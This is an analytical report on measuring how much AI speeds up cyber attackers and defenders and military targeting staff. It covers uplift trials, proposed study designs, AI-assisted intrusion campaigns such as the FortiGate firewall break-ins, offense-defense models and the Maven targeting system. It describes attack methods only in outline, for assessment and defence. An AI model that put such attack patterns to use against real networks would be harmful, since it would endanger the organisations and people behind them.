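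Studies of defenders at their normal jobs are less informative about speed. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), reported that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. Most were about routine matters such as interpreting technical data or polishing reports. Only 4 per cent of the questions asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. The study had no comparison group.

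Newer models seem to have made more difference to people who look for flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, tested Mythos and other 2026 models on more than 130 of its products. CyberScoop reported that the company then published advisories covering 26 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, when it usually publishes fewer than five a month. The company has not said how many hours its staff spent, so extra staff time may explain some of the increase. In a smaller effort, AISI reports that its staff used several frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform for two weeks. They found a previously unknown error in the cloud set-up that let an attacker impersonate other users, but nobody searched the same system without AI for comparison.

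### How badly people judge their own speed

Operators' own estimates of how much faster AI has made them are unreliable, though they would be far cheaper to collect than running any of these studies. METR showed why in an early 2025 trial that timed programmers rather than hackers.

Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes the METR trial, in which sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large software projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

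These models are long out of date, and the trial is no guide to how much AI helps programmers now. It was also small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the extra time tasks took with AI was 2 to 39 per cent, and a reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, argues that the real uncertainty is much greater. If results vary between studies of AI as much as they do between medical or economic trials, a repeat could have found that tasks took anywhere from less than half as long to nearly three times as long. The trial is still useful because it showed that experienced people who had just done the work could not tell whether a tool had made them faster or slower.

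METR tried again in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks now took the returning developers an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI and the newcomers 4 per cent less, but neither result was statistically significant. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to join a study that would make them work without AI.

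According to METR (2026), 30 to 50 per cent of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most lowers the measured average, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its figures. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

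In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 per cent overall. People seem to be better at guessing which tasks suit AI than how much time it saves.

Self-reported speedups have risen a lot. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) suggests that part of the gap comes from extra tasks that people would not have bothered with if AI had not made them easy. For example, a researcher might build an attractive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but it hardly helps her project. METR's own employees, who knew about the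 earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

The same problem would affect a survey of hackers. An operator who uses AI to write 20 reconnaissance tools the team never needed will honestly report a large speed-up, but the team may break into only slightly more networks.

Records of people's work are more useful than their impressions of it, but they also have limits. A METR researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven METR technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken a skilled engineer by hand, and the researcher compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time spent, depending on the person. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats these ratios as a soft upper bound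 on the gain in productivity, with the true gain substantially lower.

The largest gap between perceived and measured gains is at Anthropic. In informal polls, employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Over roughly the same period, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its index of benchmark scores. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

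The employees may have been exaggerating, but both numbers could also be roughly right, since a researcher who writes code in a twelfth of the time still has to wait for computers to finish training a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

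### The missing trial of expert attackers

No published trial appears to have timed expert attackers with and without a 2026 model. The nearest study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a real university network. It shows how good the agents were, but not how much faster they would make a person, because it didn't compare professionals who had an agent's help with those who didn't.

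The range of plausible speedups is wide. With models from 2025, technical people in RAND's trial may have worked 1.4 times as fast, and the best teams at NeuroGrid perhaps four times as fast. RAND's retest and AISI's tests both found that newer models are much better at doing long tasks on their own, so experts who use them well have probably gained more than this on the work that agents can take over. Nobody has shown how much of a real operation consists of such work.

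### A trial that would answer the question

A useful trial would recruit people who break into networks for a living and compare each person's speed with different tools. Experts differ so much in speed that, if each tool were tested on a different group, chance differences between the groups could outweigh the effect of a model. Having every expert carry out one operation with each tool largely cancels out those differences. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing software flaws, uses this kind of design. Each participant solves two problems by hand and two with AI, and across the group every problem is tackled both ways.

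Tests of how much a new model speeds up attackers should probably compare it with an older model. Experts who are used to AI may refuse to give it up for a week, as METR's programmers did, and attackers in the real world have older models anyway. METR piloted such a comparison by randomly giving people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make the same piece of AI training code run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the marginal gain directly, but it was a first test on a single task unrelated to hacking.

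With two practice networks of similar difficulty, four groups of experts would be enough to balance the tools, the networks and the order.

| Group | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Network 1, older model | Network 2, new model |
| B | Network 1, new model | Network 2, older model |
| C | Network 2, older model | Network 1, new model |
| D | Network 2, new model | Network 1, older model |

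If network 2 turns out to be easier, it helps both models equally. The same is true if people get faster with practice.

The number of experts depends mostly on the size of the speed-up. Suppose that an expert's times on two similar operations typically differ by a factor of two for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a speed-up of r at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the trial needs about n experts:

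n = (2.8 × ln 2 / ln r)^2

Detecting a speed-up of 1.5 takes about 23 experts, or six in each of the four groups. Detecting a speed-up of 1.11 takes about 350, which is more than any trial is likely to recruit. A developer who tests each model only against the one before it could therefore find "no significant difference" every time, even if the models together had doubled the speed of attackers. It would be better to compare each new model with the same older model for several years. Once the combined speed-up reaches two, about ten experts are enough to detect it.

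The test networks should have real defenders, because otherwise a trial would overstate the gains of a team that works fast but carelessly. Suppose a team normally carries out 50 operations a year and defenders catch five of them. With a new model it carries out 100, but the AI agents are easier to detect and defenders catch 40. The number of operations has doubled, but the number that go undetected has risen by only a third, from 45 to 60. The model could also help a team to hide, in which case counting operations would understate the gain. Sperisen and colleagues warn that including defenders makes tests much more complex and expensive, and that results will depend on how good the defenders are.

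Researchers would have to measure both elapsed time and hours of human attention. Elapsed time matters to a defender who is racing to install an update, while hours of attention determine how many operations a team can run. The two can differ a lot when people use agents, and METR's programmers found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Screen-recording software and observers in the room could help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends direct observation for trials in biology, along with detailed records of each participant's background so that researchers can see who benefits and why.

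Some experts will run out of time. Excluding them would repeat the weakness of RAND's speed figures, so the researchers should record everyone's progress each hour. They should time each step as well as the whole operation. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, the steps where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. The total time still matters because a gain on one step can be lost in later steps. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research in which developers with AI wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released didn't rise as much.

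Studies of speed should also measure the quality of the work. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, participants can test their repairs as often as they like, but the researchers then run hidden tests to catch repairs that only look right. A trial of attackers could run each finished exploit 20 times on fresh machines, because a spy has little use for one that works once and then crashes the target. The analysis should also allow for the possibility that AI slows people down. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

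The cost would be modest by the standards of AI companies. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, which proposes testing each new model on 50 tasks of about an hour, estimates a cost of around $10,000 per model with ordinary software engineers and perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. Whole operations take longer. If 24 experts each carried out two 40-hour operations, their 1,920 hours of work would cost $288,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid programmers in its first trial. Elite hackers might well charge more, and the networks and defenders would add to the total.

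Recruiting participants would be harder than funding the trial. Many of the best attackers work for governments that don't want outsiders to study their methods. Participants would also need models without the usual safeguards, or the trial would again partly measure refusals. An agency such as the NSA, whose red teams have already used Mythos on classified networks, has the experts, access and defenders to run the trial itself. It could publish the speed-up without revealing its techniques.

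## Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Measuring exactly how much AI speeds up expert attackers would not show how much more damage they do, because network defenders are getting faster too. Recorded attacks give some idea of the combined effect, but investigators usually have to reconstruct them from the files and logs left behind, so their reports mix what they saw with what they inferred.

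### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon's security researchers think one person or a small group carried out the campaign, probably for money (AWS, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, 2026).

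Some owners had left their firewall's management page open to the internet, protected only by a weak password. The attacker scanned for such pages and tried common passwords, so no flaw in the firewalls was needed. The attacker then got more passwords and a map of the network behind each firewall from its settings files. At several organisations the attacker stole the complete database of user credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which is often a step towards ransomware, though AWS reported no ransom demand.

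Amazon could see how the attacker used AI because the attacker had left working files on a publicly accessible server. The files included AI-generated attack plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker had given an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach machines that the existing tools could not get into. This is direct evidence that AI helped plan a live intrusion. Amazon inferred that AI had also written the attacker's software, from signs such as comments that merely repeated a function's name. That inference is fairly safe because the same server held so many AI-generated plans.

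AWS's judgement that the campaign would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team is less certain. The attacker averaged about 15 firewalls a day, but ordinary programs do the scanning and password-guessing, and did so long before chatbots existed. AI may have saved more time on writing scripts and on the later steps inside each network. AWS had no record of how fast the same attacker worked without AI, and its post also recommends Amazon's own security products.

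The attacker's notes record many failures. Some targets had patched the flaw or closed the port, and others ran a version that the exploit did not work on. When an exploit failed, the attacker could not repair it and moved on to easier victims. A skilled operator could have repaired some of these exploits, and Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that today's AI systems all work better when skilled people use them. The campaign therefore probably understates what an expert could do with the same help. The failures are also good evidence that ordinary patching still works against an attacker who uses AI at every stage.

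### The zero-day that Google reported

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the exploit, a Python script that gets past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for managing computers.

The script contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score, which are good evidence that AI wrote it. Google had "high confidence" that AI had also helped to find the flaw, but the code's style is weaker evidence of that. Google's other reason was the type of flaw, an exception that a developer had written into the login check and that defeated the check's purpose. Conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, whereas language models are good at noticing such contradictions,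 though a good human researcher could notice them too.

The zero-day exploit that Google says criminals built with AI may never have worked on a victim. Google thinks it may have prevented the planned attacks by discovering the exploit, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors probably interfered. The criminals would also have needed a valid username and password for each target. The vendor has issued a patch, so the case may have left defenders better off.

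Google's observations of state hackers are more relevant to skilled operators. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. A Chinese group, APT27, used Google's Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably managed a network of relays for hiding the source of its attacks. As in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, there is little doubt that the operators used AI, but it is much less clear how many hours they saved. Google's view that APT45's stock of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI is a judgement rather than a measurement of labour.

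### What the British counts show

The number of serious incidents in Britain fell, according to NCSC figures reported in ITPro for the later year and in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) for the year before. It should have risen if faster attackers were already doing much more damage.

| September to August | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the NCSC | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
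| Incidents that needed its support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

The fall is only weak evidence that AI has done little harm. The earlier year, when nationally significant incidents jumped from 89 to 204, may have been the unusual one. Victims do not report every attack, and the totals do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so models of its class existed for less than half of the latest year.

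The totals also depend heavily on definitions. Horne said in June that the NCSC had dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026). Many of these apparently did not count as nationally significant.

A government survey also found no surge in attacks. In 2025–26, 43 per cent of British businesses suffered a breach or attack, roughly the same as the year before, and the figure for ransomware fell from 3 to 1 per cent, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* (2026).

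The NCSC saw attackers using AI, but techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that none of this use enabled a new class of attack. People who worry about faster operators would expect this finding, because a team can use AI to work faster without changing its methods.

Security companies' figures on the speed of attackers need even more caution. A common one is the average time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack. Suppose a company knows of ten flaws that attackers used 20 days after publication and five zero-days that they used 30 days before it. The average is:

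(10 × 20 − 5 × 30) / 15 = 3.3 days

If the company finds one more such zero-day the next year, the average falls to 1.25 days. Attackers would look more than twice as fast, although nobody had turned a published fix into an exploit any sooner. The companies that publish these averages also mainly see their own customers' incidents, and they sell products they say will speed up response.

### Attacks by AI agents since September 2026

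The NCSC's count closed on 31 August, just before the agency noticed a change. Since September, organisations in several sectors have reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). The agents run on frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn, free programs built for authorised security tests. Attackers connect them to cheap open models or to illegally resold access to commercial ones.

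The agents broke into some organisations and disrupted others by trying weak passwords and abusing the interfaces through which programs exchange data. They used neither new software flaws nor old ones that owners had failed to patch, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The NCSC thinks AI tools can now take minutes to find weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

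This is some of the best public evidence that AI has increased the number of successful attacks. But a "significant" rise is hard to interpret without a starting figure, and a free tool that automates break-ins would attract some attackers whether or not it used AI. The security company Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Those figures count installations, some of which probably belong to legitimate testers.

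Defenders can respond without using AI. The NCSC's advice of 24 November includes limiting how many requests an account can make and planting false passwords where no legitimate user would look. An agent that tries one of these passwords sets off an alarm and wastes some of its time and budget.

### What defenders have found and fixed

Project Glasswing gives organisations that maintain important software a chance to search it for flaws with Mythos before attackers have a comparable model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find 271 flaws and has fixed them, according to security expert Bruce Schneier's essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*

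AI's role is easier to establish here than in most attacks, because Mozilla knows which model it ran. The total does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used, or how many Mozilla would have found with an older model. Schneier writes that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Firefox is also a favourable case for defenders because it normally updates itself, so a fix reaches most users without anyone planning an upgrade.

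The NCSC's Project DROMOS is at an earlier stage. Its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, but techUK doesn't say how many were real or how many the government has fixed. If there were 400 and an engineer needed two hours to check each one, the checking alone would take 800 hours. Google is trying to automate both finding flaws, with an AI system called Big Sleep, and repairing them, with another called CodeMender.

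The PHP2Shell flaws of autumn 2026 show how much work remains after someone finds a flaw. Many websites use the programming language PHP, so thousands of separate owners may have to fix a serious flaw in it. The NCSC sent 110,000 warnings, but Infosecurity Magazine did not report how many recipients acted on them or how quickly. The time between a fix's release and its installation is probably the most useful number for judging defenders, and it is also missing for Firefox and DROMOS.

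Some British programmes aim to shorten that delay or catch intruders sooner. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service rose by 52 per cent in a year, and the service alerted 8,500 organisations that an intruder might already be in their systems. The national Cyber Shield is a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies data and a platform, and companies and open-source developers build defensive agents to run on that platform. It is too early to judge whether those agents will work.

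### Why more effort can help attackers first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, extra investment helps attackers when both sides are spending little and helps defenders when both are spending a lot. AI that speeds up everyone's search for flaws works like extra investment on both sides, so it could have the same effect.

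A simplified version of the cyber case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them separately, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. Defenders fix all the flaws they find, so attackers can use only those that they found and the defenders missed:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10 per cent of them, attackers find ten. On average, defenders have fixed one of those, which leaves nine that attackers can use. When each side finds half, attackers find 50 and can use 25. When each side finds 90 per cent, defenders have fixed 81 of the 90 flaws that attackers find, which again leaves nine. Better tools therefore help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help defenders.

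However, an attacker may need only one flaw. Even if each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws, there is about a 63 per cent chance that attackers have at least one they can use. The chance drops to about 10 per cent if each side finds 99.9 per cent. Defenders therefore have to search very thoroughly to be safe from a patient attacker with a single target.

One flaw is rarely enough to complete an operation, though. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict, counts the need to get through every layer of defence as an advantage for defenders. Suppose an intruder must get past five layers undetected and has a 60 per cent chance at each. The chance of getting past all five is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each layer to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 33 per cent. Moderate help at every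 layer can thus make an attacker about four times as likely to succeed, but defenders can reduce that chance by adding layers. Two more of the same strength would lower it to about 21 per cent.

Defenders also choose how to build their networks and can watch what happens inside them. If the code is their own, they can search it for flaws before anyone else has seen it. They don't have this advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read the same code. The NCSC expects people to use frontier AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

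### Why slow patching changes the result

The formula assumes that every machine gets each fix at once. In practice, developers publish a fix and thousands of organisations then have to install it, while attackers study it. On a machine that never gets the fixes, attackers can use all the flaws that defenders have published as well as those that only the attackers know about. If u is the share of machines without the fixes, the average number of usable flaws per machine is:

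100 × [p × (1 − p) + u × p]

| Share of flaws each side finds | Every machine patched | 10% of machines unpatched | 50% of machines unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| 30% | 21 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 70% | 21 | 28 | 56 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 54 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

The first column of results shows the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe described, but the pattern almost disappears in the last column, where half of the machines go unpatched. There, better searching helps attackers a great deal at first and later hardly helps defenders. At that later stage, owners would gain far more from installing the fixes they already have than from searching better for new flaws.

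The formula also covers the case where defenders get a better model first, which is the idea behind Glasswing. Suppose defenders go from finding 10 per cent of the flaws to finding 50 per cent, while attackers stay at 10 per cent. On a patched machine, the number of usable flaws falls from nine to five. But if half the machines are unpatched, the average across all machines rises from 14 to 30, because defenders have published 40 more flaws for attackers to study.

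This is too pessimistic, since attackers cannot turn every published fix into an exploit. If they do so for two in five fixes, close to Mythos's rate on the Windows kernel flaws, the average rises only from 11 to 15. Even so, early access can make well-run organisations safer and neglected ones less safe.

Leaving the flaws alone would still be a mistake, because attackers' models will improve too. If attackers can find 90 per cent of the flaws themselves and exploit every published fix, and half of the machines stay unpatched, the average number of usable flaws falls from 86 to 70 when defenders find 50 per cent of the flaws instead of 10 per cent. In this model, publishing more fixes lowers the average whenever the share of flaws that attackers would have found anyway is larger than the share of machines that stay unpatched, so the case for finding and fixing flaws first gets stronger as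 attackers improve.

Attackers also reach a point where extra speed gains them little. Suppose a company installs each fix after 30 days and attackers need ten days to write an exploit, so the company is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, or 45 per cent longer. Even an instant exploit would add only one day to that. If the company then halves its own time to 15 days, it is exposed for 14 days, less than before the attackers had AI.

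Mythos took 31 minutes to produce the first Windows exploit, so attackers who have such a model may already have gained most of the speed they can. They can still use the time they save to attack more flaws. But most of the remaining delay is on the defenders' side, so defenders have more room to speed up.

### The NCSC official's case that attackers gain more

Chismon, an official at the NCSC, has argued that AI may help attackers more than defenders. The security executives whose replies appeared in Global Security Mag discussed one part of the argument at length, that defenders cannot use AI agents as freely as attackers can. A defensive agent works on systems its owner needs, so it can cause the kind of disruption it is meant to prevent. A hospital that let an agent disconnect any device behaving oddly would risk cutting off a scanner in use. A ransomware gang has much less to lose if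 its agent crashes a victim's server.

The NCSC has proposed judging each automated action by how powerful it is, how widely it applies, how critical the affected systems are, how confident the organisation is about introducing it and how easy it is to reverse. This is sensible, but each assessment takes time, and attackers do not have to make them.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, gave the best reply, writing that attackers cannot give an agent broad access and leave it unsupervised either. The agent might scan the wrong target, contact the victim or leave evidence that identifies the operator, who could then go to prison. A defender whose agent breaks a remote-access connection might face an awkward review or a lawsuit, but probably not an arrest. Krell therefore thinks the defenders' problem is easier to solve. They can approve a class of small, reversible actions in advance,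 test them, and require human approval for the rest.

The FortiGate campaign partly supports both of them. The attacker carelessly left plans, passwords and victims' data on an open server, where Amazon found them, so Krell is right that operators who rely on AI can expose themselves. But the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls before the campaign ended, and Amazon did not report an arrest. The threat of prison also does little to deter intelligence officers, or criminals in countries that will not extradite them.

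The second half of Krell's reply is more convincing, at least for modern office networks. A security team can safely let software block a suspicious address or reset a password, because someone can undo either in minutes. A change to a power station's controls is much harder to undo, and Chismon's argument is strongest for systems of that kind.

Lydia Zhang, of Ridge Security, agreed with Chismon that attackers adopt new technology more easily, but she described a demonstration in which a testing tool and a coding agent cut critical flaws from ten to zero in four runs. Her company sells security testing, and a demonstration doesn't need most of the approvals that worried Chismon. The NCSC itself seems to think the outcome is still open. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a post that the institute wrote with the NCSC on how organisations can "retain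 a defender advantage" as AI improves.

### The years before old systems are replaced

Schneier expects a more dangerous period before defenders gain the advantage. In the short term, he thinks, finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it, and many systems cannot take updates or do not get them. Later, he expects developers to use AI to find and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software, so new programs will reach users with far fewer flaws.

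How long the dangerous period lasts depends mostly on how fast owners replace old equipment, and AI does not speed that up much. According to techUK, the British government's action plan of January 2026 said that legacy systems made up about 28 per cent of the government's technology. If none of them could take fixes, the formula would leave an average of about 29 usable flaws per machine even after each side had found 99 per cent. The true figure should be lower, since owners can still patch some legacy systems and disconnect others from the internet. The energy sector and many other kinds of critical infrastructure have the same problem with old equipment, according to an interview with GCHQ in BCS's *securing the age of ai*. Attackers have recently targeted internet-connected supermarket fridges.

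Damage done in the early period can outlast it. An intruder who gets in before the owner installs a fix may have created new accounts or hidden other ways back in, which the fix will not remove. Horne said in June that hostile states were already establishing footholds in infrastructure to cause disruption during a conflict, and gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign inside American networks. A brief advantage could therefore be worth a lot to a state preparing for a war years away, though it is worth less to a criminal, who usually wants to be paid within weeks.

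The long-run argument also has a weak point, because a developer who tests a program in 2027 can use only the models of 2027, while attackers may still be searching the same program with the models of 2030. Early testing gives lasting protection only if it removes nearly all the flaws that later models could find, or if the developer keeps searching and users keep installing the fixes. The NCSC hopes to avoid some of this race by preventing whole classes of flaws through better design. That would help even against future models, but it would take many years to reach equipment already in use.

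Better code would also do little against attackers who log in with a guessed password, as the FortiGate attacker did. Manufacturers could prevent some of these attacks by refusing weak passwords or requiring a second login check. Other weaknesses come from people with legitimate access. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will come from work that AI has not yet taken over, such as niche technical skills, operations against physical equipment and the recruitment of insiders. The skills operators have without AI would then matter more than the speed they gain from it.

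## Faster military planning and targeting

The hours that skilled people can work limit a state's military strikes as well as its cyberattacks. Before an air force bombs a target, specialists have to find it, identify it, check that the attack would be lawful and choose a weapon. AI now speeds up much of this work, which can lead to more deaths even if no AI system acts on its own.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

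The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, software that US forces use to follow a battle, choose targets and plan strikes. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with drone footage. Google was an early contractor but left after its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the software in detail. A strike goes through roughly these steps:

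1. Maven puts data such as drone video, radar images and intercepted signals on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target. Analysts can confirm or reject the label.
3. A user selects a target, and the software compares the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
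4. The request goes up the chain of command for approval, still inside Maven, according to Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*.
5. A unit attacks, and analysts use the same system to examine the damage.

Most of the time saved seems to come from automating the collection and movement of data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. His percentages are from memory rather than a measurement, but they suggest that software could make a targeting staff much faster just by handling data.

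### Twenty people and 2,000

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps did it with about 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls this comparison the most striking public measure of what Maven saves.

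Taken literally, this means each person became a hundred times as productive, but Probasco did not define "performance." It could mean the number of targets per day, the minutes from detection to approval, or the share of strikes that hit the right target. A new cell could match the old one on volume and speed but hit the right target less often.

The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, whereas the corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Those targets were not hidden among civilians. Satellites, networks and computers also improved over the roughly two decades between the two cells, and not all of that improvement came from Maven.

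The two headcounts are hard to compare because "benefitted from" suggests that many of the 2,000 people supported the Iraq cell from outside it. The newer cell also had outside support, including software from at least 21 companies. If, for example, 400 of the 2,000 did work comparable to that of the new cell, and the new cell's 20 people relied on 30 others elsewhere, the ratio would be 400 to 50, and the gain would fall from a hundredfold to eightfold.

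Probasco studied how the Army and its contractors built Maven, relying on interviews and a visit to one exercise. Her account is good evidence that experienced officers thought the software saved a great deal of labour, but it doesn't establish how much it saved.

The same Army leaders hoped that units would one day work even faster, making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about choosing or dismissing targets. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions evenly and each person decided alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

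### What language models add

Maven uses computer vision for detection. Commercial language models were added later, and Anthropic supplied them until at least spring 2026. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the Pentagon expanded its own work with Anthropic in a July 2025 contract.

A former technology chief of the Maven programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions or develop courses of action. Users can also ask the system questions in ordinary English and search documents they have uploaded.

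News organisations have reported that US forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and through another Palantir system in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. These reports are credible because CSIS and others also describe the contracts and the software connection. It is much less clear what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

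The evidence for the speed figures is weaker. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) repeats her figures of about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. Nobody has published the test behind these numbers or explained what counts as processing a target.

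Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon because it refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and insisted on keeping its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then called the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In October Anthropic was asking a full appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The military is unlikely to be without a model for long, because SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply theirs for classified networks.

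The two limits Anthropic defended in the dispute were on what Claude might do without a human and on surveillance of Americans. Neither covers an officer who uses Claude to get through a target list faster, and the company had accepted decision support.

### When an adversary's staff gets faster

Faster targeting can shift the military balance between two countries even if neither buys more weapons. Suppose a mobile launcher stays in place for 30 minutes after it fires. An army that needs 45 minutes to get from a sensor reading to an approved strike will strike after the launcher has left. If AI cuts the process to 20 minutes, the same army can destroy the launcher with the weapons it already has. The army gains a new capability because the process now takes less time than the launcher stays in place, and speed gains in cyber operations can cross similar thresholds.

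A small state may also gain from needing fewer trained people. It could not recruit 2,000 targeting staff, but it might recruit 50. If the more modest eightfold saving is realistic, those 50 could do work that used to take 400.

The war with Iran suggests a limit to this danger. After three weeks, the US campaign had settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). If Maven could really process 5,000 a day, that was at least ten times as many as US forces were striking. People presumably rejected some of those 5,000, but by then a shortage of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets probably limited strikes more than processing speed did. If so, speeding up the staff further would have added few strikes, though it could still have helped them choose better targets or catch ones that moved.

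An adversary with fewer aircraft and missiles would reach that limit sooner. It would also need sensors such as satellites, which a language model doesn't provide. Anyone assessing the risk from a commercial model therefore has to consider which weapons, sensors and analysts the adversary already has. The same model could greatly help a state that has plenty of missiles but too few analysts, and do very little for a state that has enough analysts but too few missiles.

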